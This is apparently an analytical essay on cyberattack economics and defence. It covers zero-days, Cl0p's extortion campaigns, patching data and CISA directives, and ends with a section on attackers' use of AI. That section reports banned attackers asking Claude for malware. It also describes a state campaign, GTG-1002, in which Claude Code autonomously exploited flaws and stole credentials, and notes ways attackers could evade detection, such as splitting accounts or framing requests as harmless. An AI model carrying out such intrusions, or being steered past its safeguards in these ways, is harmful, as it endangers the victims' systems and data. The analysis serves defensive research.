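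Spies also gain more from staying hidden. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes a zero-day in Cisco's SD-WAN products, which manage the connections between an organisation's sites. The flaw let intruders gain administrator privileges without logging in, and they exploited it as part of activity that dated back to 2023 but became known only in 2026. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undetected for an average of 393 days. An exploit for a device that can't run monitoring software may therefore let spies steal documents for more than a year.

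### What state hackers mostly use

Even so, state groups seem to use known methods most of the time. Rob Joyce said so in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), a rare public talk he gave while running Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking unit. The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) quotes him as saying that on big corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day". He said other routes, including malicious email attachments and known but unpatched flaws, were easier, less risky and more productive. When NSA hackers tested a network, reported its weaknesses and came back two years later, they found many of the same weaknesses.

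Joyce had some reason to play down zero-days, because the NSA faced criticism for keeping flaws secret instead of telling software makers. Later that year a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked some of the agency's hacking tools, and Schneier, in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, recalled the talk with some irony. But an agency can own zero-days and rarely use them. More importantly, Joyce was talking about large networks, where thousands of people and machines offer far more ways in than a single phone or an isolated plant does.

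A systematic count broadly supports him. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) examines advanced persistent threats (APTs), the industry's name for skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. Most have links to states, though the sample includes some criminal groups, such as FIN8. From more than 500 reports and blog posts, the researchers recorded when each campaign was first seen, how the attackers got in and which flaws they exploited. The dataset covers 86 groups and 352 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020.

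The reports identified no software flaw in 190 of the campaigns, most of which used spear phishing (phishing aimed at chosen people). Of the 162 campaigns that did exploit a flaw, 119, or 73%, used only flaws that were already public. The other 43, or 12% of all campaigns, used at least one unpublished flaw. The true share could be higher, because the reports gave neither a flaw nor a way in for 38 campaigns. If all 38 had involved an unpublished flaw, the share would rise to 23%. Campaigns that nobody discovered or reported could raise it further.

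Counting flaws instead of campaigns makes the same groups look more inventive. Attackers first exploited about 40% of the flaws before publication, but other groups used many of those flaws for months or years afterwards.

State groups can rely mainly on known methods and still account for many of the zero-days that researchers find. Kutscher describes the espionage group UNC6201 exploiting a zero-day in Dell's backup software for virtual machines. Suppose state groups and spyware customers were behind all 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025, and that they ran 1,000 operations that year. If they used each zero-day in a different operation, 91% of their operations would have used none.

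It is also hard to attribute a zero-day to a state. Cisco calls the group behind the SD-WAN attacks "highly sophisticated", but that could describe a criminal group too. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups were among those exploiting the 2025 SAP flaw after the patch came out. Criminals using the CL0P name probably had the Oracle flaw before there was a patch.

Di Tizio and colleagues also estimated how well faster updating would have protected organisations against these groups. They chose five widely used programs (Microsoft Office 2016, Java and three Adobe products) and worked out which versions an organisation would have had installed each month under different update policies. They checked which campaigns exploited one of those versions. The five programs covered 44% of the campaigns that used a software flaw.

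| When the organisation updates | Updates installed, 2008 to 2020 | Campaigns that could have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after every release | 360 | 22% to 58% |
| One month after every release | 357 | 58% to 64% |
| One month after a flaw becomes public | 44 | 61% to 67% |
| Three months after every release | 350 | 72% to 75% |
| Seven months after every release | 337 | 86% to 88% |

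The figures are given as ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. The lower figure assumes that an update released in the same month came before the attack, and the higher one assumes that it came after. If the updates came first, the odds of being compromised were 4.9 times as high for an organisation that waited a month as for one that updated immediately, and the probability was about 2.6 times as high. If the attacks came first, the month's delay made little difference. Much of the benefit of fast updating therefore depends on whether the update or the attack came first within a given month, and the data are too coarse to show that.

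Organisations that waited for a flaw to become public before updating did almost as well as those that installed every release a month late, while installing about an eighth as many updates. These results suggest that installing every update late is a poor use of effort, but an organisation that can update within days may avoid many of the attacks that succeed against one that takes a month. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) therefore seems to go too far when it concludes that software updates are not the answer for anyone who wants more security.

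### One flaw, thousands of victims

A zero-day can also pay for itself by reaching many victims. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p attacked MOVEit Transfer, a program that governments and companies use to exchange files. According to CISA's *CL0P Ransomware Gang Exploits MOVEit Vulnerability* (2023), the group exploited a new flaw with SQL injection, an old technique for slipping commands to a database through a web application.

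The thefts had begun by 27 May, four days before the first patch. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* counts 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million people as of June 2024. Most of the organisations did not run the server that Cl0p broke into; Cybersecurity Dive found that 84% of the known victims were affected through an outside vendor. A few hundred break-ins therefore probably account for most of the damage.

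An old exploit would have worked only on servers whose owners had not patched them. With a zero-day, Cl0p could reach nearly every exposed server for a few days, and it seems to have planned around that time limit. It stole data without encrypting anything, which Emsisoft thinks was a way to steal from as many organisations as possible before the patch arrived. Cl0p had done something similar in January 2023, when it claimed about 130 victims in ten days through a zero-day in GoAnywhere, another file-transfer product. CISA found no sign that the intruders had moved from those servers into the rest of the victims' networks.

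Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortion, forecast in *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from MOVEit. Its hypothetical example of an expensive attack has a criminal paying $500,000 for a zero-day. Nobody outside the group knows what Cl0p's exploit cost, but at that price the forecast income would be at least 150 times the cost. Averaged over all 2,773 organisations, that income is only about $27,000 to $36,000 each, so a $500,000 exploit would have lost money if used against just one typical organisation.

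Almost all the money came from a few victims. Those who paid gave several times that quarter's average ransom of $740,144, so a single payment could have covered a $500,000 exploit.

Cl0p has repeated the plan with less success, against Cleo, another maker of file-transfer software, in late 2024 and against Oracle in 2025. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that the economics weakened substantially with each campaign. In one that affected several hundred organisations, none of the victims Coveware dealt with paid. Many MOVEit victims could work out what Cl0p had taken, and the files stolen through Cleo were not very sensitive. Coveware thought the Oracle campaign came close to ideal conditions for extortion, partly because victims lacked the forensic ability that had helped MOVEit victims. Its figures cover only its own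 clients, and companies that hire a negotiator may differ from those that don't.

In 2026 Cl0p moved on to Windchill, software that manufacturers use to manage product designs. Its maker, PTC, issued a warning on 17 June and patches soon followed, but intruders were already installing backdoors, according to LeMagIT's *Cl0p revient avec une nouvelle campagne d'exploitation de vulnérabilité* (2026). Extortion emails began to arrive on 20 July, sometimes addressed to hundreds of people in the same organisation. By 19 August, Cl0p had named more than 40 alleged victims, including Shell and Philips, according to Kovacs's *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (2026).

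If returns are falling, the cost explanation has to account for Cl0p's persistence. One very large payment may still make a campaign profitable even when almost no victims pay. Cl0p may also be repeating a plan that no longer works, which would count against premise 2. Its earnings from Windchill would help decide between these explanations, but they aren't public.

Little in these campaigns is new except the flaw. Cl0p picks a widely used business program, steals files quickly, and emails the victims weeks later. It spends money or effort on a new flaw because an old method would reach too few victims.

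### From email to the telephone

Attackers may also have to change methods because defenders have blocked an easier one. Email phishing was the starting point for 22% of the intrusions Mandiant traced in 2022, 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, when voice phishing reached 11%. Kutscher attributes the fall to better automated controls and says attackers have turned to live conversation. This is plausible because a filter can examine an email's links and attachments before anyone reads it but can't examine a phone call, and a caller can also answer the victim's doubts.

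The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Google began separating live deception from email in its 2025 figures, so some of the last drop may be relabelling. Email and voice phishing together made up 17% of intrusions in 2025, compared with 14% for email in 2024, so deception as a whole may not have declined. The fall between 2022 and 2024 came before this change, but email's share could have fallen because other kinds of intrusion became more common.

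Phone calls may have replaced stolen credentials as much as they replaced email. Stolen credentials fell seven points, from 16% of Mandiant's traced intrusions in 2024 to 9% in 2025, while email fell eight. Mandiant's full report describes a group, UNC3944, whose members phone help desks, pose as employees, and ask for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication. A May edition of The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes two other groups that direct employees to fake login pages by phone, text or email, then register their own devices for multi-factor authentication.

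The callers' requests are probably the best evidence that defences caused at least part of the change. If a bought password were still enough to get in, attackers wouldn't need to persuade a help desk to reset the second proof of identity. But this suggests that multi-factor authentication was the defence that mattered, whereas Kutscher's explanation for the fall in email phishing sounds more like better filtering.

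Larger payments could have produced the same shift even if email worked as well as ever, because they make a laborious phone call worthwhile. Veeam (2025), which owns Coveware, reports that three prominent extortion groups had abandoned mass attacks for targeted impersonation. The average ransom payment doubled in one quarter, to $1.13 million, as larger companies paid to keep stolen data private.

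Other data also suggest that filters have not closed off email in general. Phishing stayed at 16% in Verizon's figures and ranked first in Cisco Talos's latest quarter. Both use broader categories than Mandiant, so the comparison is rough. Mandiant also sees many technology and financial companies, which can probably afford better filters than the public bodies that often call in Talos. If defences caused the shift, voice phishing should be most common at organisations that have strong filters and multi-factor authentication, and email phishing should persist at those that don't. Comparing the two groups in the same year would test this better than comparing one year with another.

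Better defences probably explain some of the change, but these figures can't show how much. Either way, the attackers moved to a technique that defenders already knew about.

### If every listed route closed

Attackers choose their techniques partly in response to today's defences, so the current mix can't be used to predict what they would do if defenders blocked everything on the list. Di Tizio and colleagues cite a small example of this response. In June 2014 the security company Arbor Networks published an account of a backdoor that the espionage group APT12 had been using since 2011. Another security company, FireEye, then noticed that the group had altered the backdoor. Yet the email the group sent to a Taiwanese ministry that August exploited a flaw from 2012. The group had changed the backdoor because defenders could now recognise it, but kept using an old exploit that still worked.

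Some attackers give up instead. In the second quarter of 2023, the share of ransomware victims who paid fell to 34%, then a record low. Coveware attributes the fall to investment in security, recovery and staff training. Attacks using Dharma and Phobos, two long-established kinds of ransomware used against small businesses, fell by about 37% from the year before, but the more skilled criminals who had used them moved to a newer kit called 8base. Cl0p responded to the lower payment rate by demanding far more from each victim.

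A hypothetical example shows why the attackers who don't give up matter. Suppose 100 attackers can each use a listed method for $1,000. Eighty expect to make $50,000 each, and the other 20 expect to make $1 million each. The cheapest unlisted method costs $200,000. While the listed methods still work, all 100 attackers use them, and the records show only known techniques.

If defenders block every listed method, the 80 give up and the 20 pay for a new one. The number of attacks falls by 80%, but the attackers' expected takings fall only from $24 million to $20 million, or about 17%. If victims' losses are proportional to those takings, they also fall by only about 17%. If the 20 had expected to make only $150,000 each, however, they would have given up as well, and blocking the listed methods would have stopped every attack. Breach records from before the methods were blocked would look the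 same in both cases.

The real cases of displacement don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Attackers who lost Java turned to Microsoft and Adobe software, and those who found email or passwords less useful could use the phone instead. Because they always had another listed method available, these cases show that attackers adapt, but not what they would pay for a new method if nothing on the list worked.

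The same problem affects estimates of how much it helps to update faster, because Di Tizio and colleagues replay past campaigns exactly as they happened. If an up-to-date copy of Office would have blocked an attack, they count the campaign as a failure, even though a patient state group might have phoned someone or used a zero-day instead. Their estimate that 22% of campaigns could have succeeded against an organisation that updated immediately is therefore probably too low for attackers who would have tried again.

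## Whether defending against the list works

Premise 3 is that defending against listed attacks stops most of the harm. Whether this is true depends on how many attacks the list covers, how many organisations adopt the defences, and how much damage the remaining attacks do.

### Coverage, execution and harm in one calculation

Suppose that 95 out of 100 attempted break-ins use methods on the list. 60% of organisations have installed the listed defences, which stop 90% of the attempts that use those methods. For simplicity, this example assumes that attackers target all organisations equally and that an attempt that meets no defence always succeeds.

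Of the 95 attempts that use listed methods, 57 hit organisations with the defences, and 5.7 of those succeed. The other 38 hit organisations without the defences, and all of them succeed. The total is 43.7 successes, or about 44% of all attempts. Unlisted methods add at most 5 more successes, and fewer if some of those attempts fail for other reasons.

If every organisation installed the defences, only 9.5 listed attempts would succeed, and still at most 5 unlisted ones. Missing defences therefore account for about 34 of the 49 successes in the original case. On these figures, installing defences against listed attacks matters far more than anticipating new ones.

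The results change if an unlisted attack does twenty times as much damage as a listed one. The table measures harm in units of one listed break-in and assumes that all five unlisted attempts succeed.

| | 60% have the defences | All have the defences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful listed attacks | 43.7 | 9.5 | 78% |
| Successful unlisted attacks | 5 | 5 | None |
| Harm if all attacks do equal damage | 48.7 | 14.5 | 70% |
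| Harm if an unlisted attack does 20 times the damage | 143.7 | 109.5 | 24% |

In the last row, even defences that stopped every listed attack would leave 100 units of harm.

The best use of money also changes between the two cases. Instead of finishing the list, an organisation could pay for tested backups and better separation between its systems, which limit the damage however an intruder got in. If these halved the harm from every successful attack while installation stayed at 60%, they would leave 24.4 units of harm in the equal-damage case, more than the 14.5 left by finishing the list. In the twenty-times case they would leave 71.9, far less than the 109.5 left by finishing the list.

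The figure of twenty is invented, but unlisted attacks can cause more than half the harm at a lower multiple. The threshold is about nine times the damage of a listed attack with 60% installation, and about twice with full installation. The calculation also assumes that attackers whose methods stop working don't switch to unlisted ones, so it probably overstates the benefit of defending against the list.

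### What the coverage figures count

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has tried to measure coverage with its Community Defense Model. CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense* describes how analysts used industry data to pick the five leading types of attack, identified the ATT&CK techniques each type requires, and matched those techniques to the safeguards in CIS's own list of controls.

The CIS Controls consist of 18 controls, divided into 153 safeguards. CIS (2021) reports that these safeguards defend against about 86% of the techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK. According to Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, the full set covers 91% of the techniques used across the five types of attack, and a smaller set, which CIS calls essential cyber hygiene, covers 77%. Even for targeted intrusions, the smaller set covers 83% of techniques, according to a CIS press release (2021).

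The 83% figure for targeted intrusions is the share of techniques for which a relevant basic safeguard exists, not the share of intrusions that basic precautions stop. The model doesn't measure how often a safeguard works, and it counts a technique that attackers use every day the same as one they hardly ever use. It also covers only techniques listed in ATT&CK, so it can't show how many attacks fall outside that list. Even among listed techniques, about one in seven has no matching safeguard.

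Defences that cover most known techniques can stop almost every intrusion or almost none. If an attack has five stages with ten possible techniques at each, and the defences block nine of the ten at every stage, coverage is 90%. An intruder who picks at random and gets one try at each stage will complete the attack about once in 100,000 attempts, while one who knows the unblocked technique at each stage will succeed every time. Real attackers are somewhere in between, and those who study a target first are closer to the second case.

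The model is due for revision. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) announces a third version for 2026, still based on matching safeguards to ATT&CK.

Researchers have also tested how well vulnerabilities are mitigated by the controls in Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations for having basic technical controls, such as keeping software up to date and limiting who can use which accounts. For the standard certificate, a certification body verifies the organisation's self-assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, summarises two studies by Such and colleagues. In 2015 they analysed 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet and judged that the controls mitigated 99% of them. In 2019 they looked at 20 small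 and medium-sized firms and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29% and did not mitigate 1.5%.

The drop from 99% to 69% is probably because real firms are messier than a list of vulnerabilities, though the two studies also used different samples. Both studies support the view that a short list of controls deals with most known flaws. Neither measured break-ins, and researchers can only test controls against vulnerabilities they know about.

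### Insurance claims and the firms behind them

Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. Pye Tait Consulting cites claims from 2022 in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. A minister put the figure at 92% in a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, and said the UK government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. A later UK government press release repeats the 92% figure and describes it as "proving it works".

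This evidence is good but not proof, because nobody assigned the certificates at random. Organisations that apply for one may already be more careful, a possibility Pye Tait Consulting raises. Most of the certified organisations it surveyed thought they would have put the controls in place anyway. Certified organisations also rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. The scheme may have made them more worried, or worried organisations may be more likely to sign up.

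A difference in carefulness could produce the whole gap. Suppose certification has no effect, and 1% of careful organisations make a claim each year, compared with 9% of careless ones. If every certified organisation is careful and only half the others are, the claim rates will be 1% and 5%, so certified organisations will make 80% fewer claims. But careless organisations would have to be nine times as likely to make a claim for reasons unrelated to the certificate. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably account for some of the gap, but the data can't show how much.

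An opposite bias would make the controls look less effective than they are, because some of the uncertified organisations in the insurance comparison will have had the same defences. In a 2023 survey cited by Pye Tait Consulting, 20% of businesses, and 61% of large ones, said they followed the controls in all five of the scheme's areas. Far fewer had certificates. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts the number at just over 31,000 out of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or under 1%.

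"92% less likely to make a claim" describes a rate, but the wording in the press release, "92% fewer insurance claims", could describe a count. If 10,000 uncertified organisations make 100 claims and 800 certified ones make 8, the certified group makes 92% fewer claims, but both groups have a claim rate of 1%. The minister's version and the comparison between holders of the same policy suggest that the insurers did calculate rates. Publishing the number of organisations in each group would remove the doubt.

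The minister also said that organisations which require their suppliers to get certified are known to have fewer incidents involving suppliers. Pye Tait Consulting asked 315 current and former certificate holders whether they had noticed fewer of these incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk. Only 8% said yes, 35% said no, and 57% found it too hard to tell. This survey gives the claim little support, though the minister may have had better data than people's impressions.

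A sounder study would offer free help with the controls to a randomly chosen half of a large group of applicants, then compare losses across the two halves after a year or two, whether or not those offered help used it. This would avoid the bias that arises when careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls. The study would also have to record how each intruder got in, because a fall in listed attacks could hide a rise in other kinds.

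Evidence for individual controls is harder to get, since a certificate covers several at once and claims data can't separate their effects. For example, Cafcass, which advises English family courts on children's welfare, told Pye Tait Consulting that using multi-factor authentication had probably reduced the number of successful attacks, but this is an informed opinion with no comparison group.

Comparing accounts with and without a second proof of identity in the same company would not be enough either. Administrators often protect the accounts most attractive to attackers first, which would make the control look weaker than it is. Attackers who encounter it on one account may try another instead, which would make it look stronger than it is, because some of the attacks it seems to prevent have only moved. Requiring it across whole organisations, in a random order, would avoid both problems.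 Even then, the result would apply only to the methods attackers were using to get around it at the time, and many attackers now telephone the help desk to have it reset.

### What an average conceals

Counts of claims give small and large losses equal weight. The UK government puts the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000, but very different losses could produce that average. Each of 100 incidents might cost £195,000, or 99 might cost £95,000 each and one about £10.1 million. In the second case, the largest incident accounts for just over half the total, and a control that prevented 90 of the smaller ones would cut the number of incidents by 90% but the losses by only 44%.

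The insurance that comes with Cyber Essentials would be poor evidence about the £10 million case, because it is available only to organisations with a turnover under £20 million and pays out up to £25,000. If the claims comparison rests on that policy, it leaves out the largest companies, and the sums paid are little guide to the size of the worst losses. The scheme's stated purpose is also to protect against the most common attacks from the internet, not every attack.

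Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on who bears the loss. An insurer with thousands of customers can absorb one very large loss if the premiums cover it, so the average is a reasonable guide. A hospital that would have to close its emergency department can't offset that against a hundred phishing emails it blocked, and a government can't offset the loss of a power grid that way either.

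The damage ratio between listed and unlisted attacks is the hardest figure to estimate. The MOVEit flaw that Cl0p exploited was not on any list when the thefts began, and it affected more than 2,700 organisations, which suggests that the ratio can be very high when a single new flaw has many victims. But many very damaging attacks, including the one on Equifax, have used only old methods. Nobody has published losses for a large set of breaches grouped by whether the method was listed at the time, and without that data, both the 70% and the 24% in the worked example remain possible.

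### How quickly organisations fix listed flaws

The evidence on execution is much better. Verizon combined scanning data from more than 13,000 organisations to see what they did about the CISA KEV flaws found on their machines.

| | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEV flaws fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| KEV flaws fixed on none | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |
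| KEV flaws in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |

In 2025, organisations had fixed the remaining 58% of flaws on some machines but not others. Since only about a quarter of flaws were fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably covers only that quarter. A median for all flaws would have to be longer.

Verizon's other measure looks more encouraging because it counts each affected machine separately. After 28 days, 35% of these cases were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, and the share eventually levelled off at about 9%. The two measures can both be right, because a company that patches 950 of its 1,000 computers has closed 95% of its cases but counts as having only partly fixed the flaw. An intruder may need just one of the other 50, although the company may have had good reasons to leave some unpatched, such as having cut them off from the network.

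Security teams did more work in 2025, even though the share of cases they closed within 28 days fell. The dataset grew from 296 million cases in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, from about the same number of organisations. Applying Verizon's percentages to those totals gives about 216 million cases closed within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60%. The number still open after 28 days rose from 80 million to 184 million. Some of the growth in cases may come from more thorough scanning, but teams still did the extra work of closing them.

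The same thing happened with early patching. In 2025, organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but the share of cases fixed that early fell from 17% to 12%.

In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of cases were still open seven days after detection, regardless of the volume of cases or how well developed the organisation's procedures were. Verizon suggests that this may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no amount of effort can overcome.

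That claim goes further than the data. Some delay is unavoidable, because a firm has to find the affected machines, check that the patch won't break anything and schedule a restart. But four years of similar results show only what organisations did under the deadlines and budgets they had. Few had reason to try to patch every listed flaw within seven days when the official American deadline for most new ones was two weeks.

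Organisations also leave security work other than patching undone. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Half of those problems were resolved within a month. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months, even though a company can change a weak password without waiting for a software maker to release a fix.

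### From two weeks to three days

American federal agencies have had to fix KEV flaws by set deadlines since 2021. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the binding operational directive that created the KEV catalog, gave agencies two weeks by default to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier was assigned before 2021. CISA could shorten the deadline in an emergency and granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't fix a machine in time had to take it off the network.

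CISA worked from a list because attackers had exploited less than 4% of all published flaws, and many flaws with high severity scores had never been used in a real attack. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive had no penalty for missing a deadline.

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a replacement approach. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines by four yes-or-no questions:

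- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can untrusted users reach the affected machine from a public network?
- Could an attacker automate every step needed to exploit the flaw?
- Would exploiting it give total control of the machine, as opposed to partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to three of these questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. The deadlines below condense the sixteen combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

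| Conditions met | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| In KEV, with no more than one other | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, and either exposed with neither of the other two, or automatable but not exposed | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed and not automatable | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

If the flaw is in KEV and gives an attacker total control, agencies with a three-day deadline must also check the machine for signs of a break-in. CyberScoop reports that agencies have 180 days from the directive's release to start meeting the deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026. The directive binds only civilian federal agencies, though CISA's acting director urged others to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy.

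The biggest change for enumeration is that a flaw can now have a three-day deadline before anyone is known to have exploited it. The deadline applies if the flaw is exposed, automatable and gives total control, even if it is not in KEV. CISA still uses a list of disclosed flaws, but it is partly replacing a record of past attacks with a forecast of which flaws attackers will want.

Sorting flaws by the four questions might have protected both of the servers that a federal agency lost through GeoServer in 2024. If CISA had judged the flaw automatable and capable of giving an attacker total control, and had counted the deadline from disclosure on 30 June, the agency would have had to patch by 3 July, eight days before the first break-in. This sorting doesn't help with a secret flaw, which has no CVE to assess and no patch to install.

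### Neglected or unworkable

Verizon and the Center for Internet Security (CIS) both read the 2026 data as a case for doing the basics better. Verizon calls for "refinement, not revolution", and CIS repeats the phrase and recommends applying foundational practices consistently. The worked example supports this reading, because most of its successful attacks use techniques with known defenses, as long as unlisted attacks aren't much more damaging than listed ones.

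One objection is that a defence works only if people can apply it in time. Every entry on the list may be worth fixing, but the list fails as a whole if it grows faster than organisations can patch. Organisations fixed far more flaws in 2025 than in 2024 but still fell further behind, and attackers now begin exploiting many flaws within days of disclosure, or earlier.

For account security, neglect is the better explanation. Multi-factor authentication and password rules are a short list of controls that changes slowly, so an organisation that has set them up properly doesn't have to keep up with attackers every week. Organisations that take eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions could do it faster.

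Software flaws are different, because new ones keep arriving and the deadline depends on the attacker. The complaint about the list is stronger here, at least if the list treats every entry as equally urgent. But an organisation that can close only 35 of 100 cases in a week will still meet every three-day deadline if ten cases qualify for one and it deals with those first. If 50 qualify, it will miss at least 15 of them even with a whole week. The new directive therefore depends less on agencies patching faster overall than on the urgent group staying small and containing the right flaws.

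CISA could check this from its own records. For each flaw that attackers begin exploiting, it could look up the patching deadline that applied the day before. If most were already in the three-day group, agencies could concentrate on a short list and be reasonably safe from newly exploited flaws that have patches. If many had a deadline of 60 days or none until the next upgrade, agencies could meet every deadline and still be patching the wrong flaws first.

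## How attackers have used AI so far

Sorting flaws by urgency helps only while attackers rely on flaws and techniques that defenders can identify in advance. AI could make this sorting less useful by making new techniques easier to develop. Alternatively, it could let more people use existing techniques, faster and against more targets. Breach records don't reliably show which is happening, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. But a company that runs an AI model can see some of what attackers ask the model to do.

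### Requests from 793 banned attackers

For its 2026 DBIR, Verizon worked with Anthropic on data about 793 attackers whom Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their behaviour to ATT&CK techniques, counting a technique whether the attacker asked Claude for code or had Claude carry out the step. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

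Verizon's analysts judged how common these techniques were by counting the programs that used each one in MITRE's list of known malware and hacking tools. The median observation involved a technique used by 55 listed programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique used by one listed program or none. Attackers often wanted help with basic tasks such as disguising files or removing forensic evidence. One of the rare requests involved tampering with the firmware that starts a computer.

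Verizon acknowledges that "rare" means uncommon within ATT&CK, not new. Techniques missing from ATT&CK have no tool count, so the measure can't rule out that attackers invented new ones. It does show that they made little use of AI for obscure techniques that MITRE had already described. If attackers had become more ambitious, they might have turned to these techniques first.

The 2.5% also has no baseline, because nobody has published the same measure for attackers working without AI. It would be a large increase if only 0.5% of the techniques those attackers used were rare, and a decrease if 5% were.

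New code can still use a very common technique. An AI-written program might disguise files the same way 55 known programs do but match none of their signatures. Defenders who rely on signatures could miss it, but those who monitor what programs do would still have a good chance of catching it.

Of 837 observations that concerned getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed, which Verizon takes as a sign that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful. This is weak evidence, because phishing would still account for 16% of breaches if AI doubled the number of successful attacks by every method.

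### Two accounts of the risk

Guru and colleagues later published a longer analysis of largely the same data, with results that sound more alarming.

| | Verizon | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts or attackers | 793 | 832 |
| Period | March 2025 to February 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Observations | 9,897 in the rarity analysis | 13,873 |
| Median techniques | 15 | 16 |
| Risk ratings | Under 1% High or Critical | Medium or higher rose from 33% to 56% between half-years |

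The risk figures differ mainly because Verizon groups Medium with Low, while Guru and colleagues group it with High and Critical, so the two reports could both be correct. Suppose each half-year had 100 accounts, with 33 rated Medium or higher in the first and 56 in the second. If 88 of those 89 were Medium and one was High, only 0.5% of the 200 accounts would be High or Critical.

The extra month of data added only 39 accounts, so it can explain little of the difference. The rating method may also have changed. Verizon says the ratings drew on the number of times Anthropic's systems flagged an attacker, the attacker's technical sophistication and the product used. Guru and colleagues add together scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The two analyses probably counted observations differently too, since the number of observations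 grew by 40%, far more than 39 accounts could plausibly add.

The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret. The most common techniques hardly changed during the year, and the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. But Guru and colleagues found a modest shift from preparation towards work inside a victim's network. Requests about finding accounts on the network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. If many accounts started just below the threshold for Medium, a small increase in their scores could have moved many of them over it.

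Part of the increase may also come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The score measures concern rather than damage, so an attacker who builds working malware with Claude can score highly on the model's contribution even if nobody ever finds a victim. This is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but a 23-point rise in the share of risky accounts does not mean that harm rose by the same amount.

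Most attackers were still using AI to prepare attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts studied used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts studied.

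### The espionage campaign with ordinary techniques

The group with the highest possible score, 100, was GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source tools for testing network security. The agent ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and decided what to do next. People stepped in only at a few key moments. Guru and colleagues report that the operation broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

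GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, and several accounts rated Low used more than 30. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so technique count explains about 7% of the variation in the score.

ATT&CK has no number for this kind of orchestration, but it has numbers for many of the individual steps, such as logging in to other machines remotely and packaging stolen data. Defenders could therefore still detect the steps, though they would have less time to respond.

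In the profit formula, orchestration mainly lowers the cost per target. A human team has to spend time exploring each victim's network, but an agent can do much of that work on several networks at once. Organisations too small to justify a skilled intruder's time could become worth attacking, even if the agent used no new techniques.

### Who gets banned

Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those it had caught, keeping ones with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, so they aren't a random sample of attackers who use AI. An attacker who split a project across several accounts, or described each part as harmless programming, would be less likely to be included. One who ran a model on a private computer would never appear. If skilled attackers take these precautions more often, the sample understates what the best of them do with AI.

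It may also exaggerate the danger from the rest, because people can ask for help with a technique without ever using it successfully. Some people banned for writing malware may never have deployed it.

Attackers in the study misused products that were generally available at the time. These did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Guru and colleagues describe as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. The data therefore provide little evidence about what attackers would do with a model that could readily find new flaws for them.

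### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

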